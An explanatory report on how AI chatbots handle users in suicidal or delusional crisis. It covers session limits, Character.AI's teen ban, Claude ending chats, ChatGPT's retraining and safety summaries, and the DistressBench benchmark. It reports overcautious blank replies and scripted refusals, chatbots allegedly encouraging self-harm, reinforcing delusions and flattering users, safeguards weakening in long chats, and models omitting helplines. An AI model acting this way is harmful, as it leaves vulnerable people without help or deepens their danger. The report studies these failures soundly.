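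This is the better evidence that AI use can add to loneliness, but it does little to support a reminder based on session length. Participants gave up AI for two weeks, a far bigger change than a pause in the evening. The benefit was no greater for people who normally used AI for longer each day, although it was greater for people with older accounts. Most participants mainly used ChatGPT to get things done, so the loneliness did not come only from treating a chatbot as a friend. Some said that without it they had asked friends or colleagues for help.

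Zhao and colleagues found that two weeks without AI had no significant effect on the emotional state or wider psychological wellbeing of people in an ordinary sample. This result is no reason to expect that a ten-minute break would help someone who intends to die.

Long-term overuse and acute crisis are different problems, and a session timer can only address the first. A user may state a plan to kill themselves in their second message, long before any reminder appears. Another may reach that point after three hours, just as a cheerful pop-up suggests doing something else. A break seems most likely to help someone who is manic, or whose delusion has grown over a night of chatting, because they may badly need sleep. But a reminder lets the user continue, and people in those states are likely to click "Keep chatting".

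### Character.AI's limits for under-18s

Character.AI limited younger users' use of its platform without giving them a choice. The platform hosts more than 10 million user-created AI characters. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on the platform, mentions reports of teenagers using it for as long as seven hours a day. It also notes that users receive emails from new characters, meant to get them to try more of the library, so the company was encouraging use as well as limiting it.

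On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then, they could chat for two hours a day at first, and the limit would "ramp down" to levels the company did not specify (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*). Particle News, a news aggregator, mentions short grace periods for some heavy users. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the change affected about 10% of the service's 20 million users.

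Under-18s could still read their old chats and create images, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. In place of open-ended chat, Character.AI offered them Stories, in which the user picks two or three characters, a genre and a premise, then makes choices that shape the plot. This format is hard to turn into a nightly conversation about the user's own life, which makes it safer but also removes what some under-18s had valued.

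The decision followed several lawsuits. The best known concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had spent months talking to one of the platform's chatbots before he died by suicide. TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* reports that his family allege inadequate safeguards contributed to his death. In September 2025, parents in Colorado sued over the death of their 13-year-old daughter. Two families in Texas had also sued, alleging that chatbots psychologically abused children aged 11 and 17. They said a chatbot told one child to harm himself and encouraged violence against his parents because they had restricted his screen time. Character.AI and Google, which the families had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle several of these cases, including those over the two deaths.

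The US Federal Trade Commission was also looking into seven companies, including Character.AI and OpenAI, to learn how their chatbots affect children. Character.AI said regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". This is a more serious concern than a few bad replies because better filters would not address it. If long, intimate conversations are themselves a risk, a company has to limit them.

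### Reactions and workarounds

Teenagers who commented on the change were angry or disappointed, but some were also relieved. *Character.AI will offer interactive 'Stories' to kids instead of open-ended chat* quotes one who was mad about the ban but happy that "my addiction might be over finally". Another found it disappointing but right, because people their age get addicted. These comments can't show what most affected users thought, but they do show that some teenagers wanted to stop and hadn't managed to on their own, so a reminder would have been of little use to them.

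Other users supported stronger protection for minors but saw abrupt, total restrictions as harmful, according to *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots. One pointed out that many teenagers use these apps for comfort, creativity and "getting through hard moments". A ban meant to protect teenagers from sexual content or dependency also takes away that support.

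The simplest way around the ban is to lie about one's age. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* describes the platform's age enforcement as weak and notes anecdotal evidence that young people still get in. Character.AI promised a new age-assurance system, and in the meantime it estimated users' ages partly from the kinds of characters they chose. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports that child safety advocates praised the ban but that the planned age checks raised questions. A teenager who gets in with a false birth date may be worse off than before, because the service treats them as an adult, without its protections for minors.

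China's experience with video games suggests that strict time limits may not reduce heavy use even when a government imposes them. In 2019 it restricted minors to 90 minutes of online play on most days. Zendle and colleagues (2023) analysed about seven billion hours of play from before and after the change and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming had become less common. Their data covered only part of the industry and did not identify which players were minors, so they could have missed a fall among minors. Still, a nationwide rule is harder to avoid than one company's, since a teenager who loses access to Character.AI can download another companion app within minutes.

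### The harm a cut-off may do

Meetali Jain of the Tech Justice Law Project, a lawyer for several families suing Character.AI, called the company's ban a "good first step", but told Nolan that it had not addressed the possible psychological impact of suddenly disabling access for young users who had become emotionally dependent. This concern is greater for a user who is in crisis when the service stops, because they may have no one else to talk to.

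Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, use the term "abrupt refusal secondary harm" for what can happen when a chatbot that has seemed warm and attentive hits a safety rule and replies with a scripted refusal and a phone number. They expect the user to feel rejected or ashamed and to be less willing to seek help afterwards. They argue by analogy with therapy, where ending treatment suddenly and without a transition counts as abandonment. Their only direct evidence is a handful of user reports, and they present the idea as a hypothesis for others to test.

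In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who use language models for mental health support and 21 mental health workers, and interviewed 16 of them. Participants rated scenarios in which a chatbot refused to engage, on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. On average, they rated the same-day effect 3.49, slightly on the harmful side of neutral, and the longer-term effect 4.07, about neutral. Users gave lower ratings than professionals (3.64 against 4.07).

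These averages are milder than the interviews might suggest. One man was angry and sad when ChatGPT would no longer talk to him, and felt he was losing a friend. He later thought it had been right to tell him to seek help, and noted that he lives ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre. A woman with a disability, who uses chatbots to save her energy for the people in her life, said that without ChatGPT she would just be more alone and more sad. The same refusal can therefore do good or harm depending on what other help the person has, and the provider usually does not know this. One professional warned that someone who already feels hopeless could conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me".

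Only 13 of the study's users had themselves been refused while seeking support, and the scenarios came from news reports and Reddit, where bad experiences are overrepresented. The study also measured opinions about refusals, not what people did afterwards. None of these studies has shown that a cut-off makes a suicide attempt more likely.

There is somewhat better evidence that models tend to withdraw at the wrong moment. Saltz and Leibowicz cite a 2025 test by Santos and colleagues in which few of six leading models consistently offered practical support or kept a crisis conversation open. They also cite Judd and colleagues, who found that an open model, OLMo-2-32b, became less likely to invite further conversation as the user showed more signs of suicidal risk, when a crisis counsellor would become more likely to. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) found that when a model repeats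 a refusal word for word, the user either escalates or leaves.

On this evidence, a sudden cut-off during a crisis probably harms some people, though nobody knows how often or how badly. A company could learn more by randomly assigning conversations to end abruptly or gradually. Until then, it makes sense for the chatbot to keep talking as long as its replies are safe, because the company gains little by risking the harm of a sudden cut-off.

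### Why Claude may end abusive chats but not crisis chats

Anthropic has put a version of this judgement into its rules. In August 2025, *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) announced that the two models could end conversations in the company's consumer apps. This was an easy precaution in case the models have moral status, which Anthropic is unsure about, and had little to do with users' mental health. In tests, Claude Opus 4 had shown "apparent distress" when users persistently sought harmful content, and the new ability let it leave such exchanges.

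Claude may end a chat only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed, or when the user explicitly asks it to. Anthropic directs it not to end chats when users might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. A person in crisis may well be abusive too, but under this rule Claude should still not end the chat because of the abuse. OpenAI takes a different approach to threats against other people, and in October 2026 it had a plan to end chats fixated on violence.

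In the announcement, Anthropic explained the exception only by saying that it continued to put users' wellbeing first. It gives a fuller reason in its protocol on suicide and self-harm, where it writes that Claude should remain supportive because reducing isolation, helping people regulate their emotions and making sure they feel heard are critical to stabilising a crisis. Ending the chat would work against all three. The exception is also consistent with the rule that Claude may leave only when there is no hope of a productive exchange, since in a crisis the next few messages may still help.

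Ending a chat also affects the user far less than Character.AI's ban does. The user can immediately start a new chat, or edit an earlier message and continue from there. If Claude misjudged the situation and ended a chat with somebody at risk, the conversation would be interrupted and the person might feel rejected, but they could still use Claude.

The rules on ending chats may have changed since. Claude Fable 5's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each chat, included guidelines on ending conversations. In September 2026 the developer Simon Willison noticed that a newer system prompt omitted them. The omission alone does not show whether Claude has lost the ability to end chats or follows the same rule through training.

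A related instruction in Anthropic's *System Prompts*, from the April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, bars Claude from asking users to stay once they indicate that they are ready to end the conversation. This is a sensible rule against building dependency, but in a crisis it could conflict with counsellors' practice of working on the person's safety before saying goodbye.

Character.AI's redesigned service for teenagers stops conversations at the first sign of self-harm and shows a helpline prompt, according to a summary by the news aggregator Particle News. The summary does not make clear which features this covers. If this is accurate, a teenager who mentions self-harm loses the conversation as a result, and may learn not to mention it again.

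### Long chats and softer limits

The best argument for ending some conversations anyway is that safeguards can weaken as a chat grows longer. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages with clear risk but in 86% of multi-turn scenarios, although the scenarios may also have been harder. If a model has begun to agree with a user's hopelessness or delusion, keeping the conversation open prolongs the harm, so the advice to keep talking as long as the replies are safe no longer applies.

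But a company can deal with a drifting model without sending the user away. In long conversations, Anthropic sometimes adds a note to the user's message reminding Claude of its instructions, and the session continues. A company could also move the user to a new chat and carry over a short note of any warning signs, much as OpenAI's safety summaries do between conversations. Either approach would address the drift more directly than a timer that interrupts the user.

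A company that wants a time limit could exempt conversations about suicide or self-harm. It would then need a classifier, and the limit would depend on content as well as time. The classifier's errors would matter less here than in other uses. A false positive gives extra time to someone who is not in crisis, while a missed crisis means cutting off a person in danger, so the company could set a low threshold. But users who want more time could learn to mention suicide. This seems likely among teenagers facing a strict daily limit, and it would make the same signals less reliable for human review or alerts.

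A time limit can also end a session gradually. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes two earlier designs for other kinds of app. One asks the user after 20 minutes whether to exit or continue, and the other slowly obscures the screen to give the user time to prepare for the end. For a person in distress, Ni and Yang propose that the assistant first acknowledge the feeling, then explain in plain words that its rules limit what it can do, offer at least two safe options, and help plan the next step, such as a message to a friend. A user interviewed by Tang and colleagues suggested a "listening mode", in which the person can keep writing although the AI no longer replies in its usual voice. This would keep the person from feeling shut out, but someone who writes that they are about to act needs more help than this mode provides.

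None of these endings is a warm handoff, because the person still has to make contact alone. Participants in the workshop for which Saltz and Leibowicz wrote their primer saw the handoff to human support as a largely unsolved design problem. People who text the 988 Lifeline may wait several minutes for a counsellor. If a time limit closed the chat as soon as it displayed the number, they would be alone during that wait, so the assistant should stay available at least until a person has answered.

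## Changing how the assistant replies: ChatGPT since August 2025

Keeping a conversation open during a crisis helps only if the replies are safe. This section follows ChatGPT because OpenAI has described its changes to the replies individually, often with figures, since the parents of a 16-year-old sued the company in August 2025.

### The Raine family's lawsuit

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California for wrongful death after their son Adam, who had used ChatGPT, died by suicide, according to the Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study*. The Decoder reports that the Raines and their lawyer, Jay Edelson, accuse the company of releasing the model GPT-4o despite concerns about its safety and its tendency to flatter users.

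OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT encouraged Adam to seek help, according to Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 release*. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the complaint quotes only selected parts of the chats, and that the court also needs to know "difficult facts" about Adam's mental health and life circumstances. The company submitted the transcripts under seal, and in December 2025 the family chose to keep only part of them sealed.

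OpenAI also argued that Adam had broken its terms of use, which forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. According to PC Gamer, Edelson called the response "disturbing" and objected that OpenAI was blaming everyone else, even Adam. Whether or not the argument succeeds in court, a clause in the terms of use does not protect anybody. OpenAI evidently expects some users to write that they want to hurt themselves, because it trains ChatGPT to respond when they do.

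At the end of January 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court coordinated the Raines' suit with similar ones. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 suits in all, while MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12 and reports that Murphy paused them until the court had assigned a trial judge. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT is unreasonably dangerous and that it reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves. Most of the people concerned were adults. The five people whose deaths are included in the plaintiffs' motion were aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, according to the summary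 in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in the same court, one over the death of a 15-year-old. The claims on both sides remain allegations, because coordination determines only where the cases proceed and how the parties prepare them for trial, not whether ChatGPT contributed to anyone's death.

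### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

On 26 August 2025, the day the suit became news, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones. Parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, then many messages later give an answer that its training should have prevented. A company's claim that its chatbot urged the user to get help and a family's claim that it later did harm could therefore both be true of the same conversation.

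OpenAI did not explain why this happens. One plausible cause is that a language model writes each reply as a continuation of everything before it. After hundreds of messages, the earlier replies can counteract the safety training, and if they agreed with the user, the next reply will most likely agree too. OpenAI uses this effect in its own testing. Its hardest test conversations are typically very long, with bad replies from past models inserted.

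Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, and Stanford's Brainstorm Lab saw a similar decline in several companies' chatbots, which they tested through teenagers' accounts where possible. The chatbots did fairly well in very brief exchanges about explicit problems, but their performance fell "dramatically" in prolonged conversations, Futurism reports. Prolonged conversations are closer to how young people use chatbots as confidants. McBain, who led the study of public ChatGPT conversations, said in Fortune (2025) that a chat can start innocuously and then go in various directions.

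A test that grades one reply to one message misses all of this. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models remained more than 95% reliable in a new set of long conversations, chosen because they were likely to go wrong. But a fixed transcript can't change in response to what the model writes. In the May 2026 system card (a safety report) for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI describes newer tests in which a simulated user responds to each reply, so one bad answer can lead to another. These tests more closely reproduce the failure that OpenAI described in 2025.

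### Sending sensitive chats to a reasoning model

After the suit, OpenAI first announced a change to which model answers users who seem to be in distress. ChatGPT already had a router, software that reads the conversation and chooses between a fast chat model and a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) said the router would soon send some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model such as GPT-5 Thinking, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI trains its reasoning models to consider its safety rules before they reply, and had found in tests that these models follow the rules more consistently and are harder to manipulate. By late October 2025, OpenAI was moving sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones.

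OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gives some idea of what such a switch achieves. It reports the share of replies that an automated grader found free of content OpenAI forbids. The test conversations are deliberately difficult, so failure rates are much higher than in ordinary use.

| Test | GPT-5 Instant, August 2025 | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5 Instant, October 2025 | GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025 |
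|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of delusion, psychosis or mania | 25.1% | 46.6% | 94.4% | 88.3% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 68.8% | 81.2% | 98.6% | 94.5% |
| Self-harm intent | 89.3% | 95.9% | 89.3% | 90.9% |
| Requests for self-harm instructions | 85.8% | 97.9% | 94.3% | 95.0% |

In September 2025, when the fast model was still the August version, moving a user to GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning model, would have improved the replies on all four tests. By October OpenAI had retrained the fast model, and it did twice as well as GPT-5 Thinking on delusions, psychosis and mania, though still worse on both self-harm tests. So the reasoning model isn't always safer. After the retraining, sending every distressed user to GPT-5 Thinking would have given delusional users worse replies than leaving them with the fast model. A router therefore needs to identify the kind of crisis, which is harder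 than detecting distress.

Routing also overrides the user's choice of model. Someone who has been talking to one model for weeks may notice the tone change in the middle of a difficult conversation and feel that the assistant is pulling away. Making the models' manner similar would be a better response to this problem than leaving a person in crisis with the less safe model.

### Retraining with clinicians

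On 3 October 2025, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model with a version it had retrained to handle distress better. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors had helped by writing ideal replies, rating and analysing the models' replies, or giving general advice. To train the model and measure the results, OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies. They describe the signs of each problem and good and bad ways of responding.

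The headline result was that replies falling short of OpenAI's standard had become 65% to 80% less common. That figure is an estimate from real use, and OpenAI published two other kinds of measurement with it:

| Measurement | Psychosis, mania and similar | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in substandard replies in real use, compared with GPT-5 in August | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
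| Fall in undesired replies on hard cases, as clinicians rated them, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Replies that met the standard in automated tests, August and October GPT-5 | 27%, then 92% | 77%, then 91% | 50%, then 97% |

The clinicians' ratings are the most persuasive of these figures, because people who treat patients judged about 1,800 replies. These ratings also show the smallest improvement. They do not contradict the 65% figure, because the comparison is with the older GPT-4o and on harder cases, but they suggest that many replies still fell short of a clinician's standard.

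Clinicians did not always agree on what that standard is. Pairs of them agreed on whether a reply was desirable for 71% to 77% of replies, and Platformer pointed out that they therefore disagreed on up to 29%. If they had tossed coins, they would have agreed on half. Training cannot make a model satisfy all of them, so a company has to decide whose judgement to follow.

The estimate from real use is harder to interpret because OpenAI did not publish how often replies had fallen short before. A 65% drop could be from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. About 1.2 million users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent, so if one in a hundred of them got a bad reply, that would affect 12,000 people a week. For suicide and self-harm, OpenAI credits the drop to the new model together with other safeguards, so the retraining probably accounts for only part of it.

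The automated scores depend a good deal on which test set OpenAI used. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published with the October results, the score for self-harm intent rose from 87.4% to 93.3%. In the November addendum, the same two versions both scored 89.3%. The gain on delusions, psychosis and mania was very large in both documents. This is good evidence that the retraining made ChatGPT less likely to play along with a delusion, but weaker evidence that it improved replies to people who want to die, a problem OpenAI had been working on since early 2023.

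### Less flattery, and grounding exercises

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users and praise them, is dangerous when the user is delusional. OpenAI reported that GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and gave over 25% fewer poor replies in mental health emergencies. In October, OpenAI made its published rules for model behaviour more explicit. Under these rules, the model should not affirm ungrounded beliefs that may be related to distress, and should support users' relationships with other people.

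A chatbot can also agree with a user in subtle ways. In OpenAI's example, a user who has not slept for two nights feels invincible and enthusiastically says they can drive around the clock. In August 2025, ChatGPT might have missed the danger or assumed the user was playing, and it could have encouraged the idea by asking curious questions. OpenAI planned to have it explain that lack of sleep is dangerous and recommend rest before anything else. A keyword filter would be little use here because the user expresses no distress and never mentions harm.

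The aircraft chat that OpenAI published in October shows the new approach in more detail. ChatGPT first acknowledges that the user is scared. It then says plainly that no aircraft can steal or insert thoughts, but allows that what the user saw in the sky may still feel unexplained. Next, it offers a grounding exercise to draw the user's attention back to their surroundings. It asks them to name five things they can see, four they can touch and three they can hear, then to breathe slowly and notice their feet on the floor. ChatGPT suggests talking to a professional, a friend or a doctor only after this exercise, and it ends by asking which part feels most frightening.

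This is much better than going along with the belief. The flat denial is more debatable, because people rarely give up a fixed belief when contradicted, and some may decide that ChatGPT is part of the plot. The reply is also long for someone in a panic. OpenAI's figures cover the whole retrained model, so they can't show how much the exercise contributes or whether people try it.

### Safety summaries that carry warning signs forward

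OpenAI introduced safety summaries in May 2026 for cases where the warning signs were in an earlier chat that the model has not seen. Better training on single conversations can't help in those cases.

A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes. If a serious safety concern comes up later, ChatGPT can use them to decide whether to calm the exchange, withhold details or suggest something safer. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create a note, how much earlier context it should cover and how long the model should consider it. The notes are separate from ChatGPT's general memory, and OpenAI does not specify how long it keeps them. They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but for now they leave out psychosis and mania, even though a delusion can grow over weeks of separate chats.

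OpenAI tested the change on difficult scenarios spread over several conversations. With GPT-5.5 Instant, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time, safe replies improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI had also trained its models to notice risk building up within one long conversation. In those conversations, safe replies improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others.

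These percentages are hard to judge because OpenAI did not give the underlying rates or specify whether the figures are relative gains or percentage points. The rate of safe replies cannot exceed 100%, so the earlier rate was at most 72% if the 39% is a relative gain, or 61% if it means percentage points. ChatGPT had therefore failed to give the intended reply in at least 28% of these suicide and self-harm tests before the update. The cases were hard by design, but this was seven months after the retraining, which suggests that improving replies within a chat had left a large gap between chats.

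The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factuality, over more than 4,000 evaluations. OpenAI describes them as generally accurate, but with an average of 4.34, some could still be badly wrong, and their mistakes carry over into later chats. If a note recorded a novelist's plot as the novelist's own plan, ChatGPT could be guarded in those chats for no reason the user could see. In OpenAI's tests of ordinary conversations, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the notes.

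The summary also reduces users' privacy, since the company now holds a written record of their worst moments. It is less intrusive than human review, because it works without staff reading anything.

### DistressBench: 25 models on 718 conversations

OpenAI produced all of these results, and mostly compared its models with its own earlier ones. In October 2026, Scale AI, a company that supplies AI developers with training data and evaluations, published a broader comparison. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models from ten developers on 718 English conversations about suicide and self-harm. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages. The user writes one message in 299 of the conversations and three in nearly all of the others. The situations include suicide planning, the time after an attempt, non-suicidal self-injury and psychosis.

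Each conversation comes with its own list of things a good reply should do, usually about ten. A language model drafted most of the lists, but the clinicians reworded 88.5% of the drafted criteria and added 1,731 new ones. They also gave each criterion a weight from 1 to 20 according to its importance in that conversation. A reply's score is the share of the total weight that it earns:

score = Σ wᵢℓᵢ / Σ wᵢ

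Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and ℓᵢ is 1 if the reply meets the criterion and 0 otherwise. If a clinician assigned 12 points for recognising the danger, 18 for naming the 988 Lifeline and 10 for a calming step, a reply that did only the first two would score 30 out of 40, or 75%. Each model answered every conversation three times, and its overall score is the average. In the longer conversations, only the last reply counts.

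Three language models judged every criterion, and the majority decided. To check these judges, three clinicians each labelled replies to 75 of the conversations, which gave 2,908 judgements to compare. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement, is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. It averaged 0.73 between the panel and individual clinicians, and 0.64 between pairs of clinicians. The panel therefore applies the criteria much as the clinicians do. Its higher figure doesn't mean it is wiser than they are, since a majority of three is steadier than a single person. A second panel of three different models was somewhat stricter and ranked the 25 almost identically.

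Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 scored highest, at 88.4%, and the older Llama 4 Maverick scored lowest, at 41.2%. The median model scored 71.4%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models scored slightly above the median, with Terra at 76.4%, Sol at 73.6% and Luna at 72.7%. The clinicians' reference replies scored 98.7%, but the clinicians, unlike the models, could see the criteria.

The averages conceal large differences between the kinds of criteria:

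| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid shaming or lecturing the user | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful suggestions | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Show compassion without flattery | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognise the distress and its type | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Give suitable crisis resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalate, with practical steps to reduce distress | 46.0% | 74.6% |
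| Explain that it is not a clinician or a substitute for one | 8.3% | 84.6% |

Models are good at avoiding harm but much worse at helping. A reply can be kind and contain nothing dangerous, yet offer the person no way to get through the next hour. The median model met fewer than half of the de-escalation criteria, which reward steps such as grounding exercises. The bottom row looks worse than it is because the drafting software added a disclaimer criterion to every list by default, and clinicians reduced its weight to about 5%.

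Models also did no better when the danger was greater. Their average scores were 70.0% for users who were planning to harm themselves and 71.9% for those already acting, close to the scores for less urgent stages. A crisis counsellor would respond differently once someone was planning or acting. Of the 23 situations, models scored lowest on non-suicidal self-injury, at 62.8%.

### Recognising a crisis and acting on it

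*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports on research that found chatbots are good at spotting distress but often fail to refer users to resources. DistressBench supports a weaker version of that claim. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, its reply missed at least one resource or safety step that the clinician had specified. For the best model, the figure was 15.9%.

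Rein and colleagues examined a random sample of 200 conversations in which the model had missed a step. The model offered some route to human help in 94.5% of them and named a crisis line or an emergency service in 77.0%, so most of the failures were incomplete or generic advice. It offered no route at all in 5.5%, and none adequate to the risk in 8.0%. If the sample is representative, models left about 2% of the users whose crisis they had recognised without any route to a person.

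In 21% of the sampled conversations with several turns, the model had offered help earlier but left it out of the last reply. DistressBench counts that as a failure, which seems harsh if the helpline's number is still visible two messages up. Repeating the number can also sound mechanical, but a person whose state has worsened since may need to hear it again.

To examine why models leave these steps out, Rein and colleagues showed 22 of the models their own replies next to better ones that met a missed criterion, without revealing which was which. When given the criterion, the models could nearly always pick out the reply that met it, but when asked which was the better message to send, they mostly chose their own. Cases where they recognized the reply that met the criterion but preferred their own accounted for 85% of the scoring weight they had lost. When the missing element was resources,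 they explicitly defended the omission in 39.4% of their explanations.

That makes inability an unlikely explanation. Models seem to have learned a different standard for a good reply, perhaps one in which a list of phone numbers spoils a warm message. Developers could change this with training, as OpenAI did for delusions. It is less clear whether they should adopt the clinicians' standard in every case. The models chose another model's adequate reply more often than the clinician's, so the style of the reference replies was part of the reason they rejected them.

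### What DistressBench can't show

DistressBench uses simulated users whose messages are fixed. The second message is the same regardless of how good the first reply was, so the test can't show how a model responds to a user who declines the helpline it has just offered. Three messages are also too few to reveal the failure that OpenAI admitted in 2025. Models scored lower in conversations with several turns (68.5% against 74.2%), but those conversations may have been harder.

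In a small companion set, testers held 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each with one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and deliberately tried to get unsafe replies from it. The model broke the safety rules in 18 of them, most often by flattering the user during a crisis, and reinforced a delusion in 10. These results show that long conversations can defeat safeguards, but not how often this happens with ordinary users, because the set covers only one model and the testers were trying to make it fail.

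Reply length is a bigger problem for the ranking. A longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion, and Muse Spark 1.2 wrote a median of 747 words, compared with 320 for the typical model. When Rein and colleagues adjusted for length, Muse Spark fell from first place to seventh, and GPT-5.6 Terra took first with 80.7%. The adjustment probably goes too far, because a crisis line and a safety plan take up space. Still, 747 words is a lot to read for someone who can barely concentrate, and the scoring doesn't directly penalize length. The result about missed resources does not depend much on length.

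There is little evidence that a higher score means a better reply overall. Replies that clinicians said they would send met 66.5% of the criteria on average, modestly more than the 58.2% for replies they would not send. The clinicians hardly agreed with one another on which replies to send. Nobody has linked the scores to what happens to real users, and the criteria assume American crisis services.

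Rein and colleagues tested models through an API with a standard instruction to be helpful. GPT-5.6 Terra therefore ran without ChatGPT's router, safety summaries, crisis banner or Trusted Contact alerts, so its score doesn't measure how ChatGPT as a whole responds. OpenAI has also released newer models. In September 2026, it described GPT-6 Astra as significantly safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in high-risk scenarios, including those where the danger becomes clear only from context.

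### Warmth and dependence

Callers to crisis lines do better with helpers who show empathy, so a chatbot should not respond coldly to someone in crisis. But warmth is also part of why people keep coming back. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and that the same percentage showed signs of suicidal planning or intent.

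OpenAI trains the model to be friendly while also pointing users towards other people. In one of its examples, a user writes that they like talking to AI more than to real people. ChatGPT thanks them, says it is there to add to what people give them, not replace it, and describes what other people can offer. It then asks what makes talking to ChatGPT easier. A therapist might ask the same thing, and the answer could be revealing, but the question also keeps the user in the chat.

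OpenAI described its next model, GPT-5.1 Instant, released in November 2025, as more conversational than its earlier chat model. On the hard tests, its score for emotional reliance fell from 98.6% to 94.5%, and its score for delusions, psychosis and mania fell from 94.4% to 88.3%. Early measurements with real users suggested slightly more trouble with reliance and a slight improvement on mental health, but OpenAI had little confidence in either result. It is reasonable to suspect the friendlier style, but the model differed from its predecessor in other ways, so the style may not be the cause. OpenAI noticed the drop in the reliance score only because it had begun testing for reliance a month earlier.

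An assistant can be warm without agreeing with the user, just as a counsellor can be kind to a caller without accepting that the caller's family would be better off without them. Dependence on an assistant builds up over weeks, so it makes sense for the assistant to be as warm as it can during a crisis and to encourage other relationships in the ordinary conversations before and after.

### Caution and coldness

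A model can also become so cautious that it stops helping. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has addressed this with a training method called safe completions, which teaches the model to refuse only the dangerous part of a request and help with the rest. If a distressed user asks for something that could hurt them, ChatGPT should withhold the detail but keep talking with them about why they asked. This avoids the scripted refusal that Ni and Yang warn about, and gives a more useful reply to a novelist or nurse with a good reason to ask.

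DistressBench found that Claude Fable 5 returned an empty reply in up to 7.5% of attempts. The rate was 34.2% in conversations where the user became increasingly agitated and 13.0% in those about psychosis, but only 0.8% in those about suicide planning. This suggests that an automatic filter was reacting to agitation rather than danger. Rein and colleagues could not tell whether the filter belonged to Anthropic or to the service they used to reach the model, and people who use Claude's own app may never encounter it. Fable 5.1, the model's successor, returned an empty reply in 1.7% of attempts.

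An older style of safety test, which checks only for harmful output, would have passed all of those blank replies. A blank reply is worse for the user than a clumsy referral because it gives no explanation or phone number.

How cautious a company can be depends on how its assistant responds to a suspected crisis. If ChatGPT only becomes a little gentler and asks directly about suicide, a false alarm causes the user a moment's awkwardness, so OpenAI can act on weak signs. A mistaken refusal based on the same signs would do much more harm, some of it to people who really are in crisis.

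## Referral to a helpline: the crisis banner in Claude

Some of what a person in crisis needs can only come from other people, so assistants also refer users to helplines, clinicians or people they trust. Claude may include a referral in its reply, and the app may show a crisis banner, which Claude has no part in writing.

### From a message to a helpline

A classifier scans conversations on Claude.ai in real time to detect when the user might benefit from further resources, according to a December 2025 Anthropic post. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that each of the company's classifiers is a Claude model prompted or specially trained to detect one type of harm. Several can run at once during a chat.

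The crisis classifier flags possible suicidal ideation and also fiction centred on suicide or self-harm, so novelists will sometimes see the banner. Including fiction makes sense because a story is an easy way to raise the subject without disclosing suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and novelists who don't need the banner can close it. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, a help page for users, describes the triggers more broadly, as topics that may be related to emotional distress, suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

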